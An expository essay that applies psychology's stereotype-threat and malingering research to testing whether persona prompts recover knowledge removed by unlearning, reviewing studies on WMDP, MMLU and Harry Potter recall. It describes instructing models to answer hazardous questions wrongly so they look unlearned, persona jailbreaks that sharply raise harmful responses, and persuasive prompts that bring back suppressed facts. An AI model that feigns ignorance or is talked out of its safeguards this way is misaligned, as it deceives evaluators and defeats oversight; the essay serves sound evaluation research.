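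Steele and Aronson adjusted all their group averages for the students' scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, so their finding that Black students matched white students under the neutral description applies only to students with equal SAT scores. In the first experiment, Black students had an average SAT score of 592 and white students 632, and the neutral description did not narrow that gap. Critics also object that improper use of such adjustments produces too many false positives. As Tomeh (2022) explains, the design also allows a simpler comparison of Black students under one description with Black students under the other, and meta-analyses have mostly relied on this.

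### Making one identity salient

Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady (1999) gave a mathematics test to 46 Asian American women, who are subject to two opposite stereotypes about mathematical ability. Before the test, some answered questions about their family and ethnicity, others about single-sex and mixed housing, and a control group about neither. Consistent with the stereotypes, the women reminded of their Asian identity were the most accurate, and those reminded of being women were the least accurate. These reminders accounted for about 7% of the variance in accuracy.

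Two teams repeated the experiment under the same registered plan, with the same 12 questions and a 20-minute limit. Gibson, Losee and Vitiello (2014), in *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, tested 158 women at universities in the southeastern United States. The averages fell in the predicted order, but the effect was not significant and accounted for about 1% of the variance. Among the 127 women who knew both stereotypes, it was significant and accounted for about 4%. Moon and Roeder (2014), in *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, tested 139 women at Berkeley and found no significant effect, either in the full sample or among the women who knew both stereotypes.

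| Accuracy on attempted questions | Asian identity | Control | Female identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues, women who knew both stereotypes | 63% | 55% | 51% |
| Moon and Roeder, all women | 46% | 50% | 43% |
| Moon and Roeder, women who knew both stereotypes | 47% | 50% | 43% |

The timing of one questionnaire may have affected the results. Most of the women in Gibson and colleagues' sample were asked after the test whether they knew the stereotypes, so the prime or the test itself could have influenced their answers. Selecting participants on those answers could then create a difference between the groups. Gibson and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not exclude it. Moon and Roeder avoided the problem by asking before the test, and they found no effect. However, their sample was smaller than planned, so they could have missed a modest effect.

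### Imagining life as a professor

In the closest human parallel to an expert persona, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg (1998) had students think about either university professors or soccer hooligans and then answer trivia questions that supposedly belonged to a separate study. The professor group got 55.6% right and the hooligan group 42.5%, a difference of 2.6 questions on a 20-question test. The experiment had no neutral group, so even at face value it could not show whether thinking about professors raised scores or thinking about hooligans lowered them.

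When Dijksterhuis and colleagues reran the procedure years later, they found a difference of only 2 to 3 points, and only among men. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, then organized a much larger test with a protocol that Dijksterhuis had vetted. Students spent five minutes writing about themselves as a typical professor or a typical hooligan and then answered 30 trivia questions. The main analysis covered 4,493 people in the 23 laboratories that had recruited enough men and women. The professor group scored 51.70% and the hooligan group 51.49%. The pooled difference was 0.14 points, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to 1.00. Neither men nor women showed an effect, and adding the 17 laboratories with smaller samples changed the estimate to −0.02.

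One later analysis looks more favorable to the original claim. Almost two-thirds of the students suspected a link between the writing and the trivia. When O'Donnell and colleagues dropped these students and any others who thought the writing had affected their score, the professor group led by 2.32 points, with an interval that excluded zero. With data from all 40 laboratories, the lead fell to 1.24 points and the interval included zero.

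The 2.32-point difference may also come partly from which students were excluded. The exclusion kept 660 of the 2,252 students in the professor group (29%) but 870 of the 2,241 in the hooligan group (39%), apparently because writing about a professor made people more likely to suspect a connection with a knowledge test. The remaining students were therefore no longer two randomly assigned groups. A tester can make the same mistake with a language model by scoring only the questions it answers. If a persona changes which questions the model declines, the accuracy scores being compared come from different sets of questions.

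### Larger tests of stereotype threat

A finding about women and mathematics also failed to replicate. In a sample of 45, Johns, Schmader and Martens (2005) found that women scored 0.82 standard deviations lower on a mathematics test when the experimenter presented it as a measure of gender differences. Stoevenbelt, Flore and colleagues, in *Registered Replication Report: Johns, Schmader, & Martens (2005)*, combined eight direct replications with 1,502 participants. Among the 822 women, the effect was −0.006 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.14. Men outscored women by 0.37 standard deviations, but presenting the test as a measure of gender differences did not widen the gap.

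A later version adds a ninth replication, bringing the total to 1,709 participants, and again reports no effect. An unsigned Russian commentary, *Стереотипы не влияют на женскую успешность в математике?* ("Do stereotypes not affect women's success in mathematics?"), quotes from this version. Toni Schmader, one of the original experimenters, supplied the materials and advised on the design, but the replication team wrote new mathematics tests because they were unsure how the American questions would work in Europe. They concede that these tests may have been too easy to produce the effect.

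In 2018, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts reported a registered study of 2,064 Dutch high school students. Stereotype threat had no overall effect on the girls' mathematics scores. It also had no effect among girls who identified strongly with mathematics or with their gender, among anxious girls, or on the harder questions, although the theory predicts the largest effects in these cases.

Shewach, Sackett and Quint (2019) pooled earlier experiments to estimate how much stereotype threat would affect scores on a real admissions or employment test. In the 45 samples closest to those conditions, totaling 3,532 people, threat lowered scores by 0.14 standard deviations. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be even smaller. The psychology news site PsyPost interviewed Shewach and reported their conclusion that the effects "range from negligible to small" (Dolan, 2019, *Largest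 meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat*). According to a summary by the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, there was no clear effect in studies that paid participants for good performance.

Even a small effect could matter in a real exam. Stricker and Ward studied the effect of asking for students' gender after an exam instead of before it. According to Inglis and O'Hagan's *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*, Danaher and Crandall used these data to argue that moving the question would let nearly 5,000 more American women a year earn college credit in calculus. Gibson and colleagues, however, list Stricker and Ward's study among those that found no effect.

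Small samples help to explain why the first results were so large. With ten people in each of two groups, a difference must exceed about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect were 0.14 standard deviations, only about 6% of such experiments would reach significance, and every one that did would exaggerate the effect at least sixfold or get its direction wrong. Replication Index's *Hidden figures replication failures in the stereotype threat literature* (2017) points out that several significant experiments in one article don't protect against these errors if researchers publish only the experiments that worked. Publishing results only for the personas that raised an unlearned model's score would create the same bias.

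The evidence on race is less settled, because the large studies have mostly concerned women and mathematics. Alston, Darity and colleagues repeated the design at a historically Black university and varied whether a Black woman or a white man ran the session. They found no effect of threat on scores with either experimenter. But Black students are the majority there, which may weaken the threat.

A much larger study may give a clearer answer. Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005* describes a plan to test about 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites. The plan includes three ways of raising stereotype threat and three of lowering it, with an adaptive design to find the combination that gives the strongest evidence of lower scores. The network had recruited 1,025 students by October 2022, according to *Using crowdfunding to finish the largest stereotype threat project* (2022).

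### How defenders explain the failures

In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Murphy defends stereotype threat theory on behalf of researchers who still find it useful. Murphy first argues that stereotype threat is a feeling of concern, and that lower scores are only one possible consequence. People who feel threatened may do better on an easy test because they are determined to disprove the stereotype. Scores should fall only when the situation brings the stereotype to mind, the result matters for the person's future or identity, and the test is at the limit of the person's ability. Murphy argues that many failed replications never met those conditions.

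Murphy adds that stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened, so a procedure from the 1990s may no longer create much threat. Murphy cites a forthcoming meta-analysis that finds that effects on women's mathematics scores have declined while effects on Black students have persisted. The largest study of the effect on Black students is still in progress.

The condition about difficulty has some support, since Stoevenbelt and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have been too easy. It fits less well with the Dutch study, which varied difficulty and found no effect on the harder questions either. The condition about stakes is harder to reconcile with the meta-analysis, because effects were weakest in the studies most like real exams and in those that paid for good performance. But this doesn't refute Murphy, because a small cash payment differs from a threat to someone's identity.

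Inzlicht, a psychologist who once worked on stereotype threat and now doubts it, replies that the theory used to be about gaps in test scores and is now about "how people feel in uncomfortable rooms". *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the Johns replication, argues, more usefully, that the theory must specify in advance when a stereotype should lower scores, because otherwise supporters can explain any failure by finding a condition the experiment did not meet.

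Claims that an unlearned model still has hidden knowledge can be impossible to refute in the same way, because their proponents can always suggest that the right persona has not been tried yet. That may be true, but it is testable only if they name the persona, or at least the kind of persona, before the test.

### Stereotype threat as a failure of measurement invariance

Wicherts, Dolan and Hessen (2005) treated stereotype threat as a problem with the test. If two people have the same ability and the threatened one can expect a lower score, the test lacks measurement invariance. Statisticians can check for this in patterns of scores rather than relying on what people feel.

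Their method, multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, needs a test with several parts. The analyst fits the earlier equation for a score, α + λ · ξ + ε, to all the groups at once, first with baselines α and multiples λ that can differ between groups, then with both forced to be equal. If the fit becomes much worse, at least one part of the test works differently for some group. Wicherts and colleagues applied the method to three experiments that manipulated stereotype threat to minorities or women, and found bias in tests of intelligence and mathematics.

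The method can miss bias if threat lowers the score on every part in proportion to how strongly that part depends on ability. The scores then look exactly like those of a group with less ability, and the equal baselines and multiples still fit. Random assignment avoids this problem in an experiment, because the threatened and unthreatened members of a group start with the same average ability. Comparing two existing groups on an ordinary exam can't rule out this bias, because the groups may differ in average ability.

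A tester can apply the same reasoning to an unlearned model by scoring each topic in a benchmark separately. If a persona raises scores on one topic by 20 points and leaves the others unchanged, the standard template gave a misleading score mainly on that topic, and the overall average would hide most of the problem. An even rise across all topics is just as much a failure of invariance, because the weights have not changed.

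This framework still holds despite the failed replications, which show that one proposed source of bias is weaker or rarer than psychologists believed. The 2005 analysis explains what would count as evidence of bias, whether the source is anxiety, tiredness or a badly translated question.

### Motivation and incentives

People can also score badly because they don't try. *Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing* (Duckworth et al., 2011) pooled randomized experiments with about 2,000 participants that rewarded some of them for doing well. Rewards raised IQ scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or 9.6 IQ points, and by more among people who started with low scores. If this is right, a low score on an unrewarded test may reflect low effort as well as low ability.

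Critics have questioned both the data and the size of the effect. The pooled studies included work by a researcher who later pleaded guilty to filing false research reports. *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way* (Bates and Gignac, 2022) reports three new randomized experiments with 1,201 adults. None showed a significant effect of payment, and the combined estimate was about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points. Participants who reported trying harder did score higher, but that correlation could arise because people enjoy tests they are good at.

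Researchers disagree about how much effort affects ordinary adults' scores, but nobody disputes that someone can know an answer and fail to give it. Offering an unlearned model a reward in the prompt would be another framing to test, but the human results don't provide an estimate of its effect.

### Scoring worse than chance

In medical and legal settings, psychologists sometimes have to judge whether a person is only pretending to have lost a memory or an ability. One method is a forced-choice test. The examiner shows the person a series of items, such as pictures, and later asks which of two pictures appeared in the series. Someone who remembers nothing has to guess and should get about half right. If the person gets only 35 right out of 100, guessing is an unlikely explanation, because the probability of 35 or fewer correct guesses is

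P(X ≤ 35) = Σ C(100, k) / 2^100 ≈ 0.002, summing over k from 0 to 35.

A score that low suggests that the person recognized many of the right answers and avoided them. Someone who recognized 30 right answers, avoided them all and guessed on the other 70 questions would average 35.

A score below chance reveals that a person is feigning. But a chance-level score is compatible with both complete ignorance and complete knowledge, because someone who gets half the questions right on purpose looks the same as someone who guesses.

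Avoidance is harder to detect on a four-option test because scores have less room to fall below chance. A person who knows and avoids 30% of the answers would average 17.5% instead of 25%. On 100 questions, that is only 1.7 standard errors below chance, compared with 3 on the two-option test. WMDP compensates by having more questions, with 1,273 in biology alone. On those, guessing would produce a score of 21.5% or lower only about 0.2% of the time, and a model that knew and avoided 14% of the answers would average that score.

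A biology score of 20% from an unlearned model would be more suspicious than one of 25%, although it looks like more thorough unlearning, because it would be evidence that something in the weights still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The tester would first have to rule out two other explanations. A model that always picks the same letter scores whatever share of the answer key that letter has, which could be below 25%. Shuffling the options and repeating the test would reveal this. The model might also have learned false information and choose wrong answers without retaining any trace of the right ones. If it answers the same questions correctly under a different framing, false information alone doesn't explain the low score.

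### What carries over to language models

Human testing depends on standardized administration. Examiners read a fixed script, allow a fixed time and score answers by fixed rules, so that score differences between people are less likely to come from differences between examiners. In the professor replication, the experimenter read the same introduction at every laboratory, a computer gave the remaining instructions and assigned students to groups, and each laboratory registered in advance when it would stop recruiting. A test of an unlearned model similarly needs a record of the exact prompt, the scoring rule and the personas chosen before anyone saw the results.

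A fixed script has the same weakness as a fixed template. Steele and Aronson describe a 1965 experiment by Katz, Roberts and Robinson, in which Black participants did better on part of an IQ test when the experimenter called it a test of eye-hand coordination. If every examiner had called it an intelligence test, the scores might still have been biased even though the administration was uniform.

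The methods for finding such effects also carry over to models. Testers can look for an interaction instead of a simple drop, decide on exclusions in advance, repeat striking results on new samples and publish the failures. They can also put the same question to the same model under two framings, clearing the first conversation before starting the second. Psychologists cannot do this with people, who remember a test they have already taken. Most of these experiments therefore compared different people, whose differences in ability added noise. Psychologists on both sides of the argument about priming agree that this design choice affects whether results replicate.

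The causes proposed for stereotype threat are harder to apply to language models. Steele and Aronson suggested that the threat diverts attention, raises anxiety or makes people too cautious, and in one experiment Black students who had recorded their race did report more anxiety. These explanations concern a person who belongs to a group and cares how others judge it. The human research does not show that a sentence in a prompt puts a language model in a comparable state, and a persona could change the model's answers without doing so.

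The effect sizes from the human studies also don't carry over to models, whether they come from the original findings or the failed replications. Students in the professor experiment wrote about being a professor, then answered trivia questions as themselves in what they were told was a separate study. A model with an expert persona still has the description in its prompt when it answers, and the prompt normally asks it to answer in that role. Asking students to answer each question as a professor would have been a closer comparison. Even then, the role could not have given them facts they had never learned, whereas students told to answer as hooligans could easily have given wrong answers on purpose.

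## Persona prompts on models from which nothing has been removed

To interpret a rise in an unlearned model's score under an expert persona, a tester has to know how such personas affect intact models. Researchers have studied this since 2023, mostly to find out whether it helps to tell a chatbot that it is an expert. Unlearning researchers have also tested the reverse, telling intact models to pretend ignorance of a subject and comparing their scores with those of models that had actually undergone unlearning.

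### Expert personas

Early results were mixed. In 2023, Salewski and colleagues reported that a fitting persona could raise accuracy on specialist tasks, while Gupta and colleagues reported that demographic personas such as "black person" lowered scores on reasoning tasks. Some models in Gupta's study declined to answer, one on the grounds that a physically disabled person could not do mathematical calculations.

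In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) followed up both findings with many more roles, giving seven models 162 personas that covered occupation, education, religion, politics and other traits. They also ran 30 control prompts, "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it, to measure how much wording alone changes scores. In every model, scores varied more across the personas than across the controls. The gap between the best and worst persona reached 38.56 points for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. GPT-4 had the smallest gap, at 4.58 points.

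The lowest-scoring persona in that 38.56-point gap was a person with a fascist ideology, so the low score may partly reflect the model playing the role accurately. MMLU is closer to what WMDP tests, and there the prompt with no persona ranked first overall, ahead of all 162 roles. Expert personas did better in their own subjects, though not reliably. The psychologist persona came first on psychology questions, where the prompt with no persona came third. But on health questions, the 11 medical personas had an average rank of about 59, and the prompt with no persona again came first.

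Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on open models from four families, using 2,410 MMLU questions. No role improved accuracy significantly over the question alone, and some lowered it. For two of the Qwen2.5 models, no role changed accuracy significantly. Zheng and colleagues also compared "you are a lawyer" with "you are talking to a lawyer", which assigns the identity to the user instead of the model. The second form gave slightly higher accuracy.

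Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the answers would have raised accuracy substantially, but this selection also picks up lucky guesses. When Zheng and colleagues tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than picking one at random.

Long expert personas can reduce accuracy more than short ones. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas at three lengths on six models. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert personas and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, a model correctly calculated the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given a mathematics expert persona.

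Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. They found that models trained more heavily to obey system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) lost more accuracy, but they compared only six models, which also differ in other ways. In two models trained on a stronger model's worked reasoning, every persona, whatever its field, improved reasoning, coding and science answers. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the added text rather than the expertise, which is the reason to include a neutral passage of equal length as a control.

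*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, is the most direct test of how personas affect factual accuracy. It asked six models 198 doctoral-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 300 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, repeating each question 25 times per prompt. On GPQA, no expert persona reliably helped any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models did not improve significantly with any expert persona. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained from five expert personas, including 8.9 points from an engineering expert. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

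The comparison has a weakness because the baseline system prompt already began "You are a very intelligent assistant". The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a named expertise to general praise.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the persona of an expert in the wrong field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would make it look as if the model had lost a lot of knowledge.

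All of these tests except parts of Hu's used questions with fixed answers, but results on open-ended questions are similar. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles and found only small overall differences. Expert personas did best when giving advice on medicine or psychology, while plain prompts were often better for explaining concepts. The paper concludes that personas mainly change the character of an answer.

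### Personas that should know less

Low-knowledge personas have clearer effects on some models. Basil and colleagues tested three personas: a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". All three lowered o4-mini's GPQA score, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that MMLU scores, averaged across their seven models, rose with the persona's education level, from high school to college to graduate.

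In one exception, the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's GPQA score by 9.8 points (95% interval 2.9 to 16.4, p = 0.005). Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of that model, but it may also be luck. In 50 independent comparisons with no real effect, the chance of at least one p-value that low is about 22%.

Tests on newer models suggest that a low-knowledge persona can have very little effect by itself. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had models answer reading comprehension questions as a Norwegian pupil of 10 or 11, and warned them that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 got 68.7% right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%. Balog and Bakken report no score without the persona, but it can't have lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than 2.6 points, because the maximum is 100%. However, the passages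 were in the prompt, so the test measured understanding of a text rather than recall of stored facts. It was also much easier than GPQA, so it doesn't show that low-knowledge personas have little effect on newer models in general.

*KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of what readers learn from science news, does include the missing no-persona baseline. Simulated readers answered 91.6% of questions correctly with no persona and 90.2% with a mixture of personas, compared with 35.2% for real people. Limiting how much of the article the simulated reader could retain lowered the figure to 77.6%, and offering "I don't know" as an answer lowered it to 52.9%. Most of that last drop came from abstentions, which made up 38.6% of responses. When the simulated readers did answer, they were right 86% of the time, more often than before they could abstain.

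*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes the general difficulty as getting a model to "unknow" something. A model playing a less educated person makes many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do.

Even when a persona's direct answers are convincing, the model's knowledge can show up indirectly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, gave GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models personas with little knowledge of a field and told them that they had never heard of a particular product, ingredient or organization. When asked directly whether they knew the item, two of the models each said no all 96 times. In a separate experiment, five models rated real items and invented ones with similar names on a seven-point scale, again after reading that the persona had never heard of them. If the personas had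 answered from ignorance, the real and invented items in each pair should have received about the same rating.

Real items with a good reputation scored 0.324 points higher than their invented twins, with a 95% interval from 0.243 to 0.407. Household chemicals with documented hazards scored 0.565 points lower than their twins. The second result suggests that familiarity with real names does not explain the differences by itself, since it would presumably have moved ratings the same way in both cases. The real and invented names were not perfectly matched, so part of the difference could come from how the names sound.

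This suggests a check for unlearning that doesn't depend on getting the right answer from the model. A tester could have an unlearned model rate harmless real terms from the forgotten field alongside invented ones. A consistent difference between the two sets of ratings would be a reason to look further, though the tester would also have to run the test on a model that was never taught the field, since the spelling of a technical term can hint at its meaning.

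### Telling an intact model to pretend

If an instruction can make an intact model score like an unlearned one, a low score can't show which kind of model was tested. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether instructions could do this on three unlearning benchmarks, without changing any weights.

Their first benchmark was the 300 questions from *Who's Harry Potter?*. They told the models to answer without knowledge of the books, "as if you never knew about it", and GPT-4 rated each answer's familiarity with the series from 0 to 5. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's score, but 20 steps of unlearning lowered it further. Llama-2-13B, when given the instruction, scored lower than the 7B model did after those 20 steps. GPT-4 scored below every Llama model, including those that had undergone the full unlearning procedure, largely because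 it refused to discuss Harry Potter. A person who had never heard of the books would have no reason to refuse.

The instruction also lowered Llama-2-7B's score on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of everyday reasoning, from 57.7% to 18.9%, while 120 steps of unlearning lowered it by only 2 points. A similar instruction had no effect on the second benchmark, which consists of questions about invented authors that the model had learned about in earlier fine-tuning.

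On WMDP, the third benchmark, Thaker and colleagues put one sentence before every question: "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." Liu and colleagues ran a similar baseline on five models, telling them not to give correct answers to questions in the hazardous fields. The table compares these instructions with RMU by percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Biology: plain | Biology: told to be wrong | Biology: RMU | MMLU: plain | MMLU: told to be wrong | MMLU: RMU | Reported by |
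|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 48.7 | 31.2 | 58.1 | 46.1 | 57.1 | Thaker and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B | 64.2 | 63.2 | 29.7 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 57.5 | Liu and colleagues |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 76.2 | 43.0 | 31.0 | 72.8 | 61.0 | 71.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 71.6 | 46.4 | 32.0 | 67.7 | 61.9 | 66.1 | Liu and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 77.3 | 56.4 | – | 73.9 | 69.8 | – | Liu and colleagues |
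| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 76.5 | 54.4 | – | 74.7 | 71.2 | – | Liu and colleagues |

In biology, the instruction never lowered a score as far as RMU did. But it lowered Yi's score from 76.2% to 43.0% without changing its weights. Judged by its above-chance score, the model would look as if it had lost about two-thirds of its knowledge. In chemistry, the instruction even looked more effective than RMU. It lowered Yi's score from 56.9% to 36.0%, while RMU lowered it only to 54.7%.

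One wording of the instruction lowered Zephyr's biology score by 15 points, while the other lowered it by 1. When Liu and colleagues told Zephyr to answer economics questions wrongly, its score rose from 58.1% to 61.5%. A small model may fail to follow such an instruction, so Zephyr's weak results are little evidence of how well a more capable model could pretend.

Perfect obedience would not look like ignorance either. From its plain score of 76.2%, Yi appears to know about 68% of the biology answers and guess the rest. If it avoided every answer it knew, it would be right only when it guessed, and would score

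0.32 × 25% ≈ 8%

This is far below chance, and a tester would notice. A model has to avoid three-quarters of the answers it knows to score 25%, however much it knows. If k is the share of questions whose answers it knows and p is the share of those answers it avoids, its score is k(1 − p) + (1 − k)/4, which equals 25% when p = 0.75. Yi's 43.0% corresponds to avoiding about half.

So a persona could imitate removal on a four-option test, but only if it got about as many answers wrong as guessing would. None of these instructions did that. They also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 12 points, while RMU lowered them by less than 2 points in each comparison in the table.

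A system built around the model can avoid both problems. Thaker and colleagues had a second model screen the questions, and asked for a random incorrect answer only when a question seemed unsuitable for a college exam. This lowered Zephyr's biology score to 47.5%, about as far as the plain instruction had, but left its MMLU score at 56.6%. Liu and colleagues' system, which garbles suspicious prompts, lowered all five models' biology scores to between 23% and 27% with no loss on MMLU. By the usual standard, these results are better than RMU's, although the models still have all their knowledge.

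Thaker and colleagues conclude that unlearning needs measures that distinguish prompting from changes to the weights, and they suggest evaluating the weights directly. Their results also matter for anyone who tests a hosted model from outside and usually can't see the system prompt. An instruction hidden there could account for part of a low score.

### What a persona changes inside a model

A widely discussed explanation of personas compares a language model to an author. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters while training to predict text, because predicting what someone will write requires representing the writer. Later training then refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant that users normally talk to. The idea has a long history. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic,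 are unsure how completely it explains the behavior of AI assistants.

They illustrate this with a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. The sentence would be the same either way. A wrong answer from an unlearned model is ambiguous in the same way.

The comparison also explains why expert personas add so little. An author can write a character who knows less than the author does, but cannot give a fictional chemist knowledge of chemistry that the author lacks. Marks and colleagues make the related point that a model's actual capabilities limit how it can portray a character.

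Research on activations gives some support to this picture. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. The researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Adding the resulting vector to the activations produces the trait. Adding the vector for hallucination causes the model to make up information, so a change of character can make answers false without any change to the weights.

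Subtracting a vector to suppress an unwanted trait in a finished model could lower its MMLU score. Adding the vector during training instead, which reduced the pressure on the model to learn the trait itself, hardly changed the score. This suggests that traits and knowledge are not cleanly separate in the activations, at least in the two small models the researchers used.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations while it answered in each role. In all three models, the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default Assistant. The Assistant axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over all the roles. Evaluators and consultants lie near the Assistant end, and bards and ghosts lie near the other.

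To keep a model in character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum on this axis. At chosen layers, they replaced the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation lies along it and τ is the minimum. An activation already above the minimum stays as it was, and one below it moves up to the minimum. This reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on MMLU-Pro or on tests of mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The intervention therefore changed what the models were willing to write far more than what they could answer. But it moved the models towards the Assistant, so it doesn't show whether moving them away, as a persona does, would leave their knowledge equally accessible.

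Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested knowledge more directly by using a linear probe to read from a model's activations whether it represented a statement as true or false. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, played historical figures such as Darwin. With a persona in the system prompt, it identified itself as the character every time, yet its internal representation of truth changed little. The same was true after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. On a scale from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones, this training raised the score of the character's mistaken beliefs by only 0.05.

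A different kind of training had a deeper effect on the model's picture of the facts. Models that learn a narrow bad behavior sometimes become malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one such model, false statements about historical atrocities moved up by 0.28. A prompt may leave a model's picture of the facts mostly intact, but the same can't be assumed of every method that changes the weights, including unlearning.

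Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may detect how plausible a statement is in context rather than whether the model treats it as true. The persona also had some effect. Among false claims on the same topics, the probes scored those the character would have believed as less false than those the character would have rejected.

### Why personas lower scores more easily than they raise them

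In the studies of intact models, personas significantly lowered accuracy more often than they significantly raised it. Most of the losses were modest, though, and some models hardly responded to any role. Telling models to answer wrongly lowered WMDP biology scores by as much as 33 points, but that goes further than telling them to play a character who knows little.

The asymmetry probably arises because a model answering an ordinary exam question already uses most of the knowledge it can apply. An expert role then has little to add, while a novice role, or just a long distraction, can interfere. A lack of room at the top of the scale doesn't explain the asymmetry, since Hu's models could have gained 28 points on MMLU but lost 4 to 5.

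If this is right, the asymmetry should disappear when a model withholds answers it can produce, and it does. Lu and colleagues asked their three models harmful questions with and without personas chosen to make them comply. The personas raised the share of harmful responses from 0.5–4.5% to 65.3–88.5%, a far larger effect than any expert persona had on an exam. The judges scored harmfulness, not accuracy, so the experiment does not measure knowledge. But it shows that a persona can have a large effect when the default character will not give an answer the model can produce.

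An unlearned model with suppressed knowledge might score much higher under an expert persona, if the suppression depends on something that the persona changes. A model that never had the knowledge would not, so a large rise suggests that the knowledge is still there. The two biggest gains that Basil and colleagues single out on intact models are just under 10 points, and each appeared in only one model. A rise from 27% to 45% on WMDP's biology questions would be about twice as large.

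A rise of 3 or 4 points is much harder to interpret. None of these studies tested a never-taught model, so they don't show how much an expert persona helps a model that starts near chance and has nothing to recover. Also, if a persona lowers the base model's score by 3.6 points, as Hu's short personas did on MMLU, and leaves an unlearned model at 25%, the interaction is +3.6 points even though the unlearned model has recovered nothing. A tester should therefore require the unlearned model's own score to rise, not just its score relative to the base model.

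If an expert persona doesn't raise a model's score, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. The knowledge may still be there, suppressed by something the persona doesn't affect. Telling a model that it is a lawyer, for example, does nothing if the model is refusing for an unrelated reason. The failure is stronger evidence if the same persona has already brought out suppressed knowledge in a model known to contain it, because the tester then knows that the prompt can work.

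## Role-play and claimed identities tried on unlearned models

If personas matter most when a model withholds something it can produce, they should strongly affect an unlearned model whose knowledge is suppressed. But only a few studies have varied the framing of questions put to unlearned models, and most of those questions were about novels and celebrities.

### Appeals to authority, emotion and logic

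Shah and Le (2025), in *The Limits of Obliviate*, asked whether persuasive wording could bring back facts that a model had supposedly forgotten. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 300 prompts about the Harry Potter novels in three ways, which made 1,200 prompts including the originals. The emotional versions used emotional language or personal stories, the logical versions argued for an answer or cited expertise, and the authority versions invoked respected figures, institutions or popular agreement.

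They tested these prompts on four unlearned models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. One was the model released with *Who's Harry Potter?*, and Shah and Le applied the same unlearning method to the other three. None of the rewritten prompts is strictly a persona, because none gives the model a role. An appeal to authority is closer to a claimed user identity, but it need not identify the person making the request.

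In the first version of the study, from October 2025, the unlearned models' average recall was 14.8% with the direct prompts, 24.5% with an appeal to authority and 3.1% with an emotional appeal. Shah and Le conclude that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. They compare the models to people who comply with authority figures against their own beliefs. A more mundane explanation is that a prompt citing scholars and institutions looks like the start of a reference article, which is usually followed by factual text.

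The smallest model gained most from the authority framing, with a relative increase of 128%, and the largest gained least, with 15%. Relative increases exaggerate changes from a low starting point. For example, a rise from 5% to 11.4% is a relative increase of 128%, and a rise from 30% to 34.5% is a relative increase of only 15%, but the rises are 6.4 and 4.5 percentage points. Shah and Le report a correlation of −0.93 between model size and the effect of persuasion. With one data point for each of four models, a correlation would have to be stronger than −0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. The models also came from different families, so this is weak evidence that persuasion affects larger models less.

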